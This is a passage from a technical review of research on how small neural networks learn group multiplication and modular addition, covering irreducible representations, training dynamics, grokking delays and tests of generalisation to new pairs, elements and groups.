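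One reason the theorem may not explain ordinary training is that it measures size by adding up the cubes of the neurons' lengths, while ordinary weight decay adds up their squares. Doubling a neuron's length multiplies both its contribution to the logits and its size under the theorem's measure by eight, but multiplies its weight decay penalty by only four. Weight decay therefore favours fewer, larger neurons.

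The theorem also requires 1,190 neurons for S5 and predicts that they use all six non-trivial irreps. The 128-neuron ReLU network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used two. The margin argument therefore gives a good reason to expect each neuron to use only one irrep, but it doesn't explain which irreps a network like this learns. It also describes the best possible weights without showing that training finds them.

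### Frequencies compete inside each neuron

He and colleagues (February 2026) track how the weights change as a network learns modular addition. They assume squared activations, training on the complete addition table and very small random starting weights. The network initially gives every answer almost the same probability. While it does, the loss is close to a sum of terms, one for each neuron, so the neurons barely affect each other. Lowering this loss also amounts to raising the average margin, which connects the analysis to that of Morwani and colleagues.

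The frequencies within a neuron also change independently at this stage. For one frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights and β the size of the wave in the output weights. The network uses the same weights for both inputs, so the phases match when the output phase is twice the input phase. Let D be the mismatch, twice the input phase minus the output phase. The rates of change are approximately

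- α′ = 2pαβ cos D
- β′ = pα² cos D
- D′ = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

The waves grow fastest when the mismatch D is zero, and shrink if it is more than a quarter of a turn. For the starting weights in the proof, the bracket in the last line stays positive, so D moves towards zero. As the waves get larger, they align faster, which in turn speeds up their growth.

Small initial advantages therefore become large ones. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with α = √2 β in both, and their output waves start at sizes 1 and 0.9. The second wave is at 4.7 when the first reaches 10, and only at 8.3 when the first reaches 100. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery, with the random starting weights as tickets. They prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably wins.

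As in Gromov's formula, the unwanted waves from squaring cancel when many neurons contribute, which He and colleagues call majority voting. They tested this with 128 idealised neurons for addition modulo 23. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle, while keeping all eleven frequencies, raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing (3.14). Since the neurons barely interact early in training, the variety of frequencies and phases comes from their random starting weights.

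For ReLU networks, He and colleagues have a narrower result about a single training step. If a neuron contains one frequency with matching phases, the step strengthens that frequency without shifting its phase. It also adds weight to some multiples of the frequency, but the amount added to the r-th multiple is smaller by a factor of about r². This agrees with their experiments, in which ReLU neurons kept their main frequency and picked up faint traces of others. The result does not cover how frequencies compete when training starts from random weights. In practice, training is less stable with the square activation than with the ReLU, because the few neurons that start well aligned grow so fast that they dominate the output.

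### An energy that training climbs

In June 2026, He and colleagues extended the analysis to every finite group. They again assume squared activations, the complete table and small logits. Each neuron now has separate left and right weights, and training changes the three lists of weights while keeping the length of each list at 1. Under these conditions, training moves each neuron uphill on a quantity they call its energy. Written out for the multiplication table, the energy is

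the average over all pairs (a, b) of left(a) × right(b) × [output weight(ab) − mean output weight].

The energy is high if the output weight for the correct answer tends to have the same sign as the product of the two input weights. These are the energies of four possible neurons for S3, relative to the first:

| Weights in all three lists | Energy |
|---|---|
| sign | 1 |
| "1 stays in place", minus its mean | 0.71 |
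| standard character | 0.50 |
| one table cell only (output weights centred) | 0.37 |

A neuron that stores one cell has the lowest energy of the four, even though the complete table leaves nothing to generalise to. The gap grows for larger groups. In S5, a neuron for the standard irrep can have about 5.5 times the energy of one that stores a single cell.

The second and third neurons in the table both use only the standard irrep, but they differ in rank. Each list of weights corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix of coefficients for that irrep. The matrix for "1 stays in place" has rank one, so it uses a single direction. The matrix for the character is a multiple of the identity, so its weight is split equally between two directions. Changing that split to 60% and 40% raises the energy from 0.50 to 0.51, and putting all the weight in one direction raises it to 0.71. The arithmetic is the same as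 for a neuron split between two irreps.

He and colleagues prove that, with probability one, every neuron ends up with a single non-trivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is a different irrep). The neuron's coefficient matrices A, B and C, for the left, right and output weights, each have rank one. C is a positive multiple of BA, and similar relations give A and B from the other two. On a cyclic group, the matrices are single numbers, and these relations become phase matching.

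The energy can't rise forever, because the weights have a fixed length, so each neuron approaches a resting point, where the uphill push is zero. The proof rules out all the unwanted resting points in two steps:

1. **Negative energy, or zero energy with only the trivial irrep.** For each irrep, He and colleagues compare the size of its part in the three lists. While the energy is negative, any differences between these sizes grow. A neuron could therefore reach such a point only if the sizes were exactly equal at the start, which has probability zero.
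2. **Zero energy with a non-trivial irrep present, or positive energy with more than one direction.** At these points the energy still rises in some direction, as it does for the character neuron. A neuron can come to rest there only from a set of starting points with zero volume, much as a pencil stays on its tip only if it starts perfectly balanced.

The remaining points each have positive energy, a single irrep and rank one. The theorem applies to a simplified loss, but the true loss stays close to it for any fixed length of training if the logits start small enough.

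He and colleagues tested the theorem on a non-abelian group of 21 elements with irreps of dimensions 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Each of the 20 neurons they display had almost all its weight in one irrep and its conjugate. The second direction in the coefficient matrices shrank towards zero relative to the first, and the matrices came to satisfy the predicted relations. The network also got every product right, but He and colleagues prove perfect accuracy only for commutative groups with an odd number of elements. For those groups, they also prove that each non-trivial irrep is equally likely to dominate a neuron.

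For other groups, the energy alone does not predict which irreps the neurons learn. Low-dimensional irreps can reach higher energies, but in an experiment on S4 more neurons learned the higher-dimensional ones. He et al. attribute this to random initialisation, which gives higher-dimensional irreps more of the initial weight. Marchetti et al. found that networks learn low-dimensional irreps first, but this finding concerns the order of learning, not how many neurons learn each irrep.

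The neurons do interact later in training. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proves that neurons with similar outputs then push each other apart. Once a network with squared activations has learned some irreps, the energy has peaks only at the ones it hasn't learned. This could help a network learn all the irreps, but it makes it harder to explain why Chughtai and colleagues' S5 network learned only two.

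### From rank one to ρ-sets

For a real irrep, a neuron that satisfies the June theorem has weights uᵀρ(a)v, vᵀρ(b)w and uᵀρ(c)w, apart from scaling. The ρ-set neurons that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks have this form, with p in place of v and two minus signs that cancel in the energy. The theorem therefore predicts an important part of their finding, that the coefficient matrices have rank one and share vectors across the layers.

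This theory doesn't predict the ρ-sets themselves. For squared activations, every choice of directions u, v and w within an irrep gives the same energy. In S3, u can point to a corner of the triangle or to somewhere between two corners, and the neuron can reach 0.71 either way. But its weights are constant on cosets only for special directions, such as the corners, and the theory doesn't explain why training would find those.

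The theory also does not explain why different neurons would share the vector p, because each neuron climbs its energy separately. Unlike the square, the ReLU may favour certain directions, but He and colleagues do not analyse it for general groups. A proof that ReLU training leads to ρ-sets would have to explain both the choice of directions and the shared p.

### How many examples are enough?

The margin theorem and both proofs by He and colleagues use the complete table, so they explain why irreps appear, but not why a network correctly answers pairs held out of training. He and colleagues listed training on part of the table as an open problem in June 2026.

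Tian provides a partial answer. His energy measures how strongly a neuron's output is related to the correct answer. With squared activations and the complete table, each of its peaks belongs to one irrep or a conjugate pair. Removing training examples changes the landscape, and Tian asks how many can go before the peaks disappear. For a group of M elements, the peaks for irreps of dimension d survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of randomly chosen examples is at least a constant times

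d² M log(M/δ).

For a cyclic group, where d = 1, the required share of the table is therefore proportional to log M / M. Increasing the group size from 50 to 100 elements reduces this share by about 40%. In experiments on cyclic groups and their products, the share that networks needed to generalise also fell as the groups grew, and stayed close to the predicted curve.

The formula leaves the constant open, so for S5 it is more useful for comparing irreps than for predicting a number of cells. The standard irrep's bound is 16 times that of the sign irrep, and the six-dimensional irrep's is 36 times. This fits the results of Chughtai and colleagues, whose network learned only the sign and standard irreps, but the support is weak because the network did not learn the other four-dimensional irrep, which has the same bound as the standard one. The bound also gives only a sufficient number of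 examples, so irreps may survive with fewer.

If the training examples are poorly chosen, these peaks can vanish. Tian considers a training set in which every pair has the same answer. If one pair is more common than the others, the only peak with squared activations is a neuron that memorises that pair. With ReLU activations, he finds that memorisation spreads over many pairs.

Both kinds of peak can exist at once, and which one a network reaches then depends on how training proceeds. Tian trained networks on 20% of the table for addition modulo 127. With learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the networks learned waves, but with 0.005 they found solutions that had much higher energy and did not generalise. So on a partial table, climbing to the highest energy can lead a network away from the group's structure, and small steps may help it generalise by keeping it near a lower peak.

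Even if the peaks survive, the network can still get held-out pairs wrong, because it must also learn enough different features and give them suitable output weights. Tian proves that a sufficiently varied set of features can reproduce the complete table, but the proof assumes that variety and allows complex-valued weights. His sample bound does not show that training on part of the table will produce such a set.

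## What is the network doing during the delay before it generalises?

A network trained on S5 typically fits its training pairs within a few hundred steps, then needs tens of thousands more to generalise. In between, its accuracy hardly changes, but its weights come to encode more of the group's structure and less of the memorised answers. Researchers disagree about why this takes so long.

### Separating the rule from the memorised answers

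Nanda and colleagues tracked the change with two extra measurements of the loss. Their transformer for addition modulo 113 ended up using waves of five frequencies, so they went back through its training and calculated:

- the restricted loss, which keeps only the waves in a + b at those five frequencies and falls as the network learns the rule
- the excluded loss, which removes those frequencies and keeps everything else. It is low on the training pairs while the network relies on memorised answers, and rises as the waves take over.

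They call such quantities progress measures because they change smoothly before accuracy jumps. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on S5, keeping or removing the parts of the neurons' outputs that belong to the sign and standard irreps of the product. Both networks went through the same three phases. The table gives the phases in epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Phase | Addition modulo 113 | S5 | What changes |
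|---|---|---|---|
| memorisation | 0–1,400 | 0–2,000 | training loss and excluded loss fall |
| circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | 2,200–87,000 | excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, weights shrink |
| cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | 87,000–120,000 | loss on held-out pairs drops suddenly, weights shrink faster |

The network's accuracy on held-out pairs jumps in the last phase, when it has already learned much of the general rule. Until then, what it has memorised interferes with its answers to those pairs.

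On S5, the sign irrep appeared in the logits around epoch 250, during memorisation, but the standard irrep appeared only around epoch 50,000. Knowing the product's parity helps early on because it halves the number of possible answers, which lowers the loss from guessing from 4.8 to 4.1, but it doesn't identify the product. In another run, the loss on held-out pairs dropped once after the network had learned the standard irrep and again after it had also learned one of the five-dimensional irreps, around epoch 100,000.

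Both measures require knowing which frequencies or irreps the finished network uses, so researchers can calculate them only after training. They show that the network makes progress during the delay, but not why the progress is slow.

### Efficiency under weight decay

One explanation is that a network learns to memorise quickly, but memorising needs larger weights than generalising to produce the same logits. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. After the network has fitted every training pair, larger logits still lower the loss, while weight decay penalises the weights that produce them. Training can therefore still reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the more efficient generalising one.

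The number of training pairs determines which circuit is more efficient. For example, if memorising required one unit of squared weight per training pair and the general rule required 1,500 units regardless of the number of pairs, memorising would be more efficient with 1,000 pairs and the rule with 4,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. Grokking occurs above this size if the general circuit is also slower to learn. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits of adjustable strength, the delay disappeared when both could grow equally fast.

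Experiments on transformers trained on addition modulo 113 tested this account. As the training set grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used the general rule did not. Both results varied a lot between random starting points.

The account also led Varma and colleagues to a new prediction, that a network which has already generalised should return to memorising if it is trained further on fewer pairs than the critical number. They trained networks on the full table and then on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero, an effect they call ungrokking. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to this size, because weight decay penalises both circuits. Near the critical number of pairs, at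 least six of 200 networks trained from scratch ended with only middling accuracy on held-out pairs, such as 83%.

These predictions are good evidence for the account when training uses weight decay. But grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in the division run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is therefore incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits. They do not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

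### From lazy to rich learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an answer to that question. In lazy training, the weights barely move from their starting values w₀, so the network's output is close to

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

At first, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) works as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only adjusts how they are weighted. This can be enough to fit the training pairs. But if the random starting features don't suit the task, the network generalises only once the features change. This change is called rich learning.

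To show that weight decay is not essential to grokking, Kumar and colleagues trained a 100-neuron network without it, using plain gradient descent on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23. The network still grokked, although the total size of its weights increased throughout training.

They then multiplied the network's output by a constant, adjusting the learning rate to keep the early speed of training the same. A large constant makes training lazier, because tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training pairs. The delay was longer with larger constants. In the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, a constant of 0.15 removed the delay almost entirely.

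*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) later supported this picture with a formal analysis in which a fast phase leads to the lazy solution and a slow phase drifts towards the rich one. On this account, weight decay can start or speed up the second phase, but other causes are possible. Kumar and colleagues do not predict how long the transition takes, however, and they say that the role of optimisers such as Adam, which most grokking experiments use, is poorly understood.

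### Does the size of the weights set the delay?

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal role of weight size as unclear. Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) tested that role on modular addition in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. In ordinary training, networks with the same modulus and weight decay generalised at nearly the same total weight size. Khanh and colleagues then rescaled the weights after every step to keep their total size at a chosen value.

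The networks generalised at every weight size tested, so no particular size is necessary, but larger weights made generalisation slower. Near the usual size, increasing the weights by 10% roughly doubled the time to generalise. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because they soon returned to their usual size. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also changed how weight size affected the delay. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

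Weight size therefore affects how fast the network learns, but it doesn't explain what the network has to learn. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), from the same research group, compares networks with matched weight sizes and concludes that a change in their internal representations is a more immediate signal of generalisation than weight size.

### Grokking without a neural network

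A model with no neurons can also grok. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training pairs exactly.
2. Calculate a matrix that records which directions in the input most affect its output.
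3. Use this matrix to transform the inputs, so that those directions count for more in the next round.

For modular arithmetic with modulus 61, accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The training loss was zero in every round, so it could not be used to predict the rise.

The matrix, however, changed steadily from the start. For addition, its main blocks became circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Each entry then depends only on the difference between its row and column, counted around the clock face. For multiplication, the same pattern appeared after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers to match the group's structure.

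Circulant patterns also appeared in neural networks, and transforming the inputs with random circulant matrices greatly shortened the networks' training. A delay can therefore come entirely from the time it takes to learn suitable features, without weight decay or gradient descent. The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay in an ordinary neural network has this cause, since a round of refitting is very different from a training step.

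### A target computed from the multiplication table

Circulant matrices suit cyclic groups. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) work out suitable features for any finite group before training begins. They hypothesise that the delay is the time a network takes to find a particular subspace, the "target subspace".

Each row of an S5 network's embedding matrix is a list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation. The question is which subspace of these lists the network needs. Replacing a with ga and b with bh changes the product from ab to gabh, which only renames elements. A subspace that the task itself picks out should therefore stay the same under these changes. If P is the matrix that projects lists onto the subspace, it has to commute with every left shift L_g and every right shift. This leaves few possibilities:

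1. If P commutes with all right shifts, it has the form Σ t(g)L_g for some function t.
2. If P also commutes with all left shifts, t has the same value on conjugate elements. It is then a weighted sum of characters, so P is a weighted sum Σ cᵢPᵢ of the projections onto the irrep subspaces.
3. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so cᵢ² = cᵢ, and every weight is 0 or 1.

The subspace must therefore consist of complete irrep subspaces, and the chosen irreps must be faithful as a set. Every subspace that meets both conditions is a target subspace, and the experiments use the smallest one.

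For S3, the smallest target subspace belongs to the standard irrep and has four of the six dimensions. It contains the lists whose values add up to zero over the three swaps and over the three other elements. S5 has two equally small target subspaces, one for the standard irrep and one for its product with the sign irrep, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions.

### From 64,050 steps to 150

Jeong and colleagues trained the usual one-hidden-layer network on 40% of the S5 table from 20 random starting points. All 20 networks had memorised the training pairs by step 400. They reached 95% accuracy on held-out pairs after a median of 64,050 steps (range 27,600 to 160,500).

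When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings and output weights to the target subspace, the median time to generalisation fell to 150 steps. These networks generalised before they had fitted all the training pairs, which took 220 steps. Projecting the weights onto the subspace only once, at the start, was still enough for generalisation within 270 steps.

This does not offer a practical shortcut, because computing the subspace requires the complete multiplication table, including the held-out cells. The confined network receives information that an ordinary one has to work out from its training pairs. The comparison is useful for diagnosing the delay, provided that other subspaces don't work as well:

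| Subspace | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| random | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| main directions of a trained network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% |
| half of the target | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% |
| cosets for one object | 5 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| cosets for all objects | 17 | 100% | 100% |

The cosets for one object record only where each permutation sends that object. Using the cosets for all five objects gives a space that contains the target, and the network again generalises in 150 steps. The matrix and coset explanations therefore share the target subspace, so these results don't favour either.

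The random subspace in the table is a poor control for speed, because the network could not even fit its training pairs. A fairer test leaves the network free to learn. Jeong and colleagues rotated the initial embeddings towards the target subspace without confining them to it. They measured alignment, the fraction of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the subspace, which is about 0.133 for random embeddings. Across 13 levels of initial alignment α, the time to generalise closely followed

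447 + 107 × α^(−3.16).

This fit gives about 1,400 steps for an alignment of one half. For ordinary networks, which Jeong and colleagues left out of the fit, it gives 63,158 steps, 1.4% below the observed median. Rotating the embeddings towards random subspaces of the same size had no clear effect on the delay.

The formula describes typical times rather than individual runs. Ordinary networks started with almost the same alignment, yet the slowest took nearly six times as long as the fastest. The exponent also ranged from 3.16 to 4.18, depending on the fit and the choice of training pairs. Jeong and colleagues derive a formula of this kind by assuming that alignment speeds up its own growth, but they have not shown that training works that way.

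### Why parity alone gives at most 1/60

If the embeddings contain only the sign irrep, all 60 even permutations have the same embedding, and so do all 60 odd ones. The network can therefore distinguish only four kinds of input pair: even–even, even–odd, odd–even and odd–odd.

Each kind contains 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs, and the network has to give the same answer to all of them. For a fixed a, the 60 choices of b give 60 different products, so each product occurs 60 times over all choices of a. The best single answer is right for 60 of the 3,600 pairs, so accuracy over the whole table is at most 1/60, regardless of the network's size or training time. For S3, the same argument gives a limit of 3/9, or one third.

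In general, the accuracy ceiling for multiplication is 1/|K|, where K is the set of elements that the chosen irreps cannot distinguish from the identity. Other tasks can have different ceilings. In the word a⁻¹b⁻¹ab, for example, elements that commute with the whole group cancel out, so a network that cannot distinguish them from the identity may still get every answer right.

The ten networks restricted to parity reached the predicted accuracy. Each got 149 of the 8,640 held-out pairs right, close to the 144 expected at an accuracy of 1/60. The exact number depends on which pairs are held out and on how the software breaks ties between logits. In 163 tests on 17 groups and four tasks, no network exceeded the limit for its own held-out pairs.

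The ceiling is mathematically proven, so no network could have exceeded it. The tests show that trained networks come close to it, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't check whether the network is searching during the delay.

### Unmodified runs and mid-training changes

Jeong and colleagues looked for evidence of a search in the 20 ordinary runs. They split the logits into a part that characters explain and a remainder, which they treat as memorisation. At step 10,000, the sign irrep made up 96% of the character part. The standard irrep overtook it only near the end of the delay, as the remainder lost its ability to predict answers. This fits the order Chughtai and colleagues observed.

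The split is only rough, because characters can leave almost half of the logit variance unexplained even in an ideal ρ-set circuit for S5. The remainder may therefore include part of the general rule.

The embeddings also moved towards the target subspace. Their median alignment with it was 0.545 when the networks generalised and 0.905 at the end of training. However, eight of the 20 networks generalised fully without ever exceeding 0.57, so generalisation doesn't require complete alignment. All 20 learned the standard irrep rather than the equally small alternative, and Jeong and colleagues don't know why.

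To test whether alignment causes generalisation, they paused the 20 runs at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings and continued training:

| Change at step 5,000 | Median speed-up |
|---|---|
| towards the target, to an alignment of 0.7 | 2.40 times |
| towards a random subspace, by the same angle | 1.10 times |
| away from the target, to an alignment of 0.05 | 0.95 times |

In every run, the network generalised sooner after the rotation towards the target than after the equally large random rotation. This is strong evidence that alignment affects the delay. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) uses structure built from labels and likewise attributes the delay to the specific structure in a network.

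The evidence is narrower than Jeong and colleagues' conclusion that grokking is a search "on every group task" they tested. Confining networks to the target subspace sped up generalisation on 12 groups, though only fivefold on S6. The observations of ordinary runs and the mid-training rotations come only from multiplication in S5. In one comparison between six-layer transformers, the ordinary network generalised at step 5,500 and the confined one at step 12,500. The method also requires one-hot inputs or an equivalent, so it doesn't apply when another network first encodes the elements arbitrarily.

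### Can measurements give an early warning?

Researchers who know the target subspace know where to look for structure during training. Sivasankar tested how early such structure becomes visible, using his measure of how many hidden units share the same strongest irrep or frequency. He counted structure as visible when the score reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps.

For multiplication modulo 59 and 97, structure became visible between memorisation and generalisation in 35 of the 39 networks that met this condition. The answers were in the order that fits the group. For modulus 113, this happened in only 12 of 20 networks, and in seven others the structure became visible no earlier than generalisation. In transformers trained on half of the S5 table, structure always became visible before generalisation, and in ten of 20 runs it did so before the network had finished memorising.

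In all 20 networks, reading the S5 activations by irrep also revealed structure earlier than ordering the elements randomly did. For D_16, this advantage disappeared once Sivasankar adjusted for the different scores of untrained networks, though his measure misses about half of the structure in that group.

A signal that appears before generalisation does not necessarily help predict it. Memorisation also came before generalisation in all 179 runs that grokked, usually by a longer interval than Sivasankar's signal, so anything that changes while a network fits its training pairs would seem to predict grokking. The time at which structure appeared was only weakly related to the time of generalisation (pooled rank correlation 0.18). Sivasankar has withdrawn his earlier claims that the signal causes and predicts grokking. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump to generalisation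 would happen.

### Do the explanations compete?

Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate what a network has to learn from how fast it learns it. The target subspace describes what an S5 network has to learn, and weight decay strongly affects how fast the network learns it. Without weight decay, ordinary networks did not generalise within 100,000 steps, while networks confined to the target subspace needed 200. Moving towards that subspace also changes the network's features, so it fits the account of lazy and rich learning.

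The delay also depends on how fast the network memorises. When Jeong and colleagues trained on small batches of pairs instead of all pairs at once, ordinary networks memorised at step 15,200 and generalised at step 19,300. The long delay disappeared, mostly because the networks generalised sooner but also because they took many more steps to memorise. Networks confined to the target subspace still generalised far earlier, at step 260.

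Shrinking weights cannot cause every case of grokking, since Kumar and colleagues' network generalised while its weights grew. A search for the right subspace doesn't explain ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule loses it when the training set shrinks. Competition between memorising and general circuits explains ungrokking much better.

The mid-training rotations also suggest that both processes matter. According to the formula for initial alignment, a network that starts with an alignment of 0.7 should generalise after about 800 steps. Networks rotated to 0.7 at step 5,000 typically needed about another 20,000 steps. They had already memorised the training pairs when they were rotated, and the rotation changed only their embeddings, so the memorised solution in the other weights probably slowed them down. Resetting the optimiser's internal state at the same time made little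 difference. Resetting the output weights as well would test more directly how much of the remaining delay comes from memorisation.

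## What can the trained network do beyond the examples it saw?

A network that has learned S5 gives the right answer for thousands of pairs it never trained on. But Jeong and colleagues point out that these pairs only recombine elements that appeared in training. Two harder tests are to give a network an element it has never received as an input and to give it a group that was absent from training. The usual network can pass only the test on new pairs, while a transformer trained differently can also handle new groups.

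### New pairs: two rows are enough in principle

Someone who knew that the S5 table was associative could work out all of it from two rows. Choose two elements s and t that generate the group, which means that every element is a product of copies of s and t. In S5, the swap (12) and the five-way cycle (12345) have this property. The rows of s and t give sx and tx for every x, and the other rows follow:

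1. Suppose we already have the row of some element c. The row of s tells us which element sc is.
2. By associativity, (sc)b = s(cb). We find cb in the row of c, then look up s(cb) in the row of s. Doing this for every b fills in the row of sc.
3. The same method gives the row of tc. Since s and t generate the group, repeating these steps eventually reaches every row.

In S3, the rows of (12) and (13) in the multiplication table are enough to work out the other rows, using associativity. For example, the row of (12) contains (12)(13) = (132), so (132)(23) = (12)((13)(23)) = (12)(132) = (13).

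Two rows of the S5 multiplication table contain 240 of its 14,400 cells, or 1.7%. One row would not be enough to determine the rest of the table, because a suitably labelled table of the cyclic group C_120 could contain exactly the same row.

Networks need much more than two rows. When Power and colleagues trained on 25 to 30% of the S5 table, which is 15 to 18 times as many cells as two rows, generalisation was already slow. But the comparison is a little unfair, since the two rows are carefully chosen and networks train on random cells.

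Associativity lets us deduce a missing product ab from three visible cells, either by splitting b into yz and using ab = (ay)z, as in the Sudoku example for S3, or by splitting a into xy and using ab = x(yb). In S5, a typical missing cell has 236 useful splits. If a random 40% of the table is visible, each split works with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%, so there are about 15 ways to deduce the cell. At 25%, about 98% of the missing cells still have at least one. At 10%, only about a fifth do, but filling those in would probably make nearly all the others deducible. By this rough estimate, deducing nearly all of the table by associativity seems to take at most a random tenth of its cells, while these networks need about a quarter.

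The estimate assumes that the missing cells are scattered at random. *Reconstruction of group multiplication tables by quadrangle criterion* cites a theorem by Drápal that a group table with n ≥ 51 rows can be completed wherever the missing cells are, as long as there are no more than about 6n of them. For S5, that is about 720 cells, or 5% of the table.

*Open Problem* (2026) describes a model by Huh whose training explicitly favours group tables, without having associativity as a rule. Each left element, right element and answer has its own n × n matrix, and the model's score for a combination of the three is the trace of the product of their matrices, divided by n. Training penalises solutions whose error rises steeply when the weights change slightly. This penalty can't go below 3n², and a table can reach that minimum only if it is a group table, possibly with its rows, columns and answers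 renamed separately. The preference for flat solutions thus replaces the associativity rule used in the two-row derivation.

### New elements: why one-hot inputs fail

If an element g never appears as an input during training, its position in the one-hot list is 0 in every example, so the weights attached to that position have no effect on the loss. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero under weight decay. If we later give the network g as an input, the neurons receive numbers that contain no information about g.

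The network may still learn about g as an answer. In S5, g is the correct answer in 118 of the remaining cells, and these train the output weights for g. But the usual network has separate input and output weights, so it has no way to connect g as an input with g as an answer.

A person could therefore work out the missing products from the table, but this network cannot. For example, if (23) is never an input in S3, a person could still read (12)(123) = (23) in the table and deduce that (23)(12) = (12)((123)(12)) = (12)(13) = (132).

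If k group elements never appear as inputs during training, the network's expected accuracy on products of one of these missing elements and a familiar element b is at most 1/k. Swapping the random starting weights of two missing elements would not affect training, so for a given b, the probability that the network gives a particular answer is the same for every missing element. The correct answers all differ, so on average the network can be right for at most one of the k elements. Like the accuracy ceilings for networks restricted to parity, this limit does not depend on training time.

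Arbitrary labels make it hard for a network to generalise to unfamiliar elements, but an input that describes the permutation can carry information about what an unfamiliar element does. *Learning the symmetric group* (2025) represents each permutation as a product of swaps. Its models were trained on permutations of a small number of objects and reached nearly 100% accuracy on permutations of many more.

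### Tests for the identity, commutativity and subgroups

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for familiar mathematical concepts in networks that had learned only to fill in a table. They hoped mathematicians could use such networks to discover structure in less familiar objects.

They trained fully connected ReLU networks and transformers with one-hot inputs on these groups:

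- cyclic groups with 64, 67, 100, 256, 257, 508 and 512 elements
- S4, S5 and S6
- the dihedral groups D_30, D_50, D_60, D_120 and D_240.

The runs they plot used 80% of the table for training and 20% for testing.

A network that learned early that the identity e leaves every element unchanged should get products of the form ge and eg right before the rest. In every experiment, accuracy on these products instead followed overall accuracy. This is evidence against a separate early rule for e, but a network with a good general rule has little need for one, and only 239 of the 14,400 cells in the S5 multiplication table involve e.

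Kvinge and colleagues also removed some elements g from training and tested whether the networks would still output g for the product ge. None did so reliably. A network with separate input and output weights can't match an input it never saw in training to the corresponding output, so it would fail this test even if it treated e specially. So the failure doesn't show that the networks hadn't learned a concept of the identity.

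One test of commutativity measured how often a network gave the same answer to ab and ba, correct or not, and compared this with its agreement on other pairs that share a correct answer. In five transformers trained on C_100, agreement between ab and ba recovered sooner during training than agreement within the other pairs. The transformers' internal activations for ab and ba were also more alike.

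When one of the two elements was missing from training, the networks' answers for ab and ba rarely agreed, but did so more often than the 1% expected from independent guesses spread evenly over 100 answers. That baseline is easy to beat without any notion of commutativity, because independent guesses confined to ten equally likely answers would agree 10% of the time. Some agreement may also come from the architecture, since a transformer uses the same embedding for an element on the left and on the right, apart from information about position. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

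The subgroup test used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. Each probe predicted whether a and b both belonged to a chosen subgroup, such as the 60 even permutations in S5 or the rotations in a dihedral group. Other probes did the same for random subsets of equal size. The probes were generally much more accurate for subgroups than for random subsets, especially in later layers.

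The comparison with random subsets is essential for fully connected networks because their one-hot input lists which elements are present, so a probe can recognise any subset at the start. A probe on a transformer reads the position of the equals sign, which initially contains no information about a or b.

Results varied widely between runs, and probes on some accurate networks performed close to chance. In transformers trained on S5, probes could not detect the even permutations if the network converged after 20 to 50 epochs, but could if it took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that solutions found by grokking are cleaner. Another possible reason is that some runs rely on the sign irrep more than others. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, one type of sign neuron is active exactly when both inputs are even, so a probe could read it directly.

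A linear probe may be able to read a subgroup that later layers don't use to produce the answer. Only an intervention such as ablation could show that the network uses the subgroup. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present but stored in a form it can't read.

### New groups: symbols that change meaning

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on products whose symbols had no fixed meaning. Each sequence contained 200 products, such as "kb = i", and for each one they randomly assigned the elements of one or more groups to 16 symbols. The symbol k might be the identity in one sequence and a reflection in the next, so storing a single multiplication table in the weights would not help. The network had to work out the current table from earlier products in the sequence.

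The training groups were C_3 to C_10 and D_3 to D_5. The network achieved almost perfect accuracy even when neither xy nor yx had appeared earlier in the sequence. It did equally well on the three groups of eight elements that it had never trained on. Todd and colleagues also tested it on other kinds of tables:

| Structure | Always associative? | Every answer once per row and column? | Accuracy on products not shown |
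|---|---|---|---|
| unseen groups of eight elements | yes | yes | near 100% |
| semigroup | yes | not necessarily | near 100% with enough examples |
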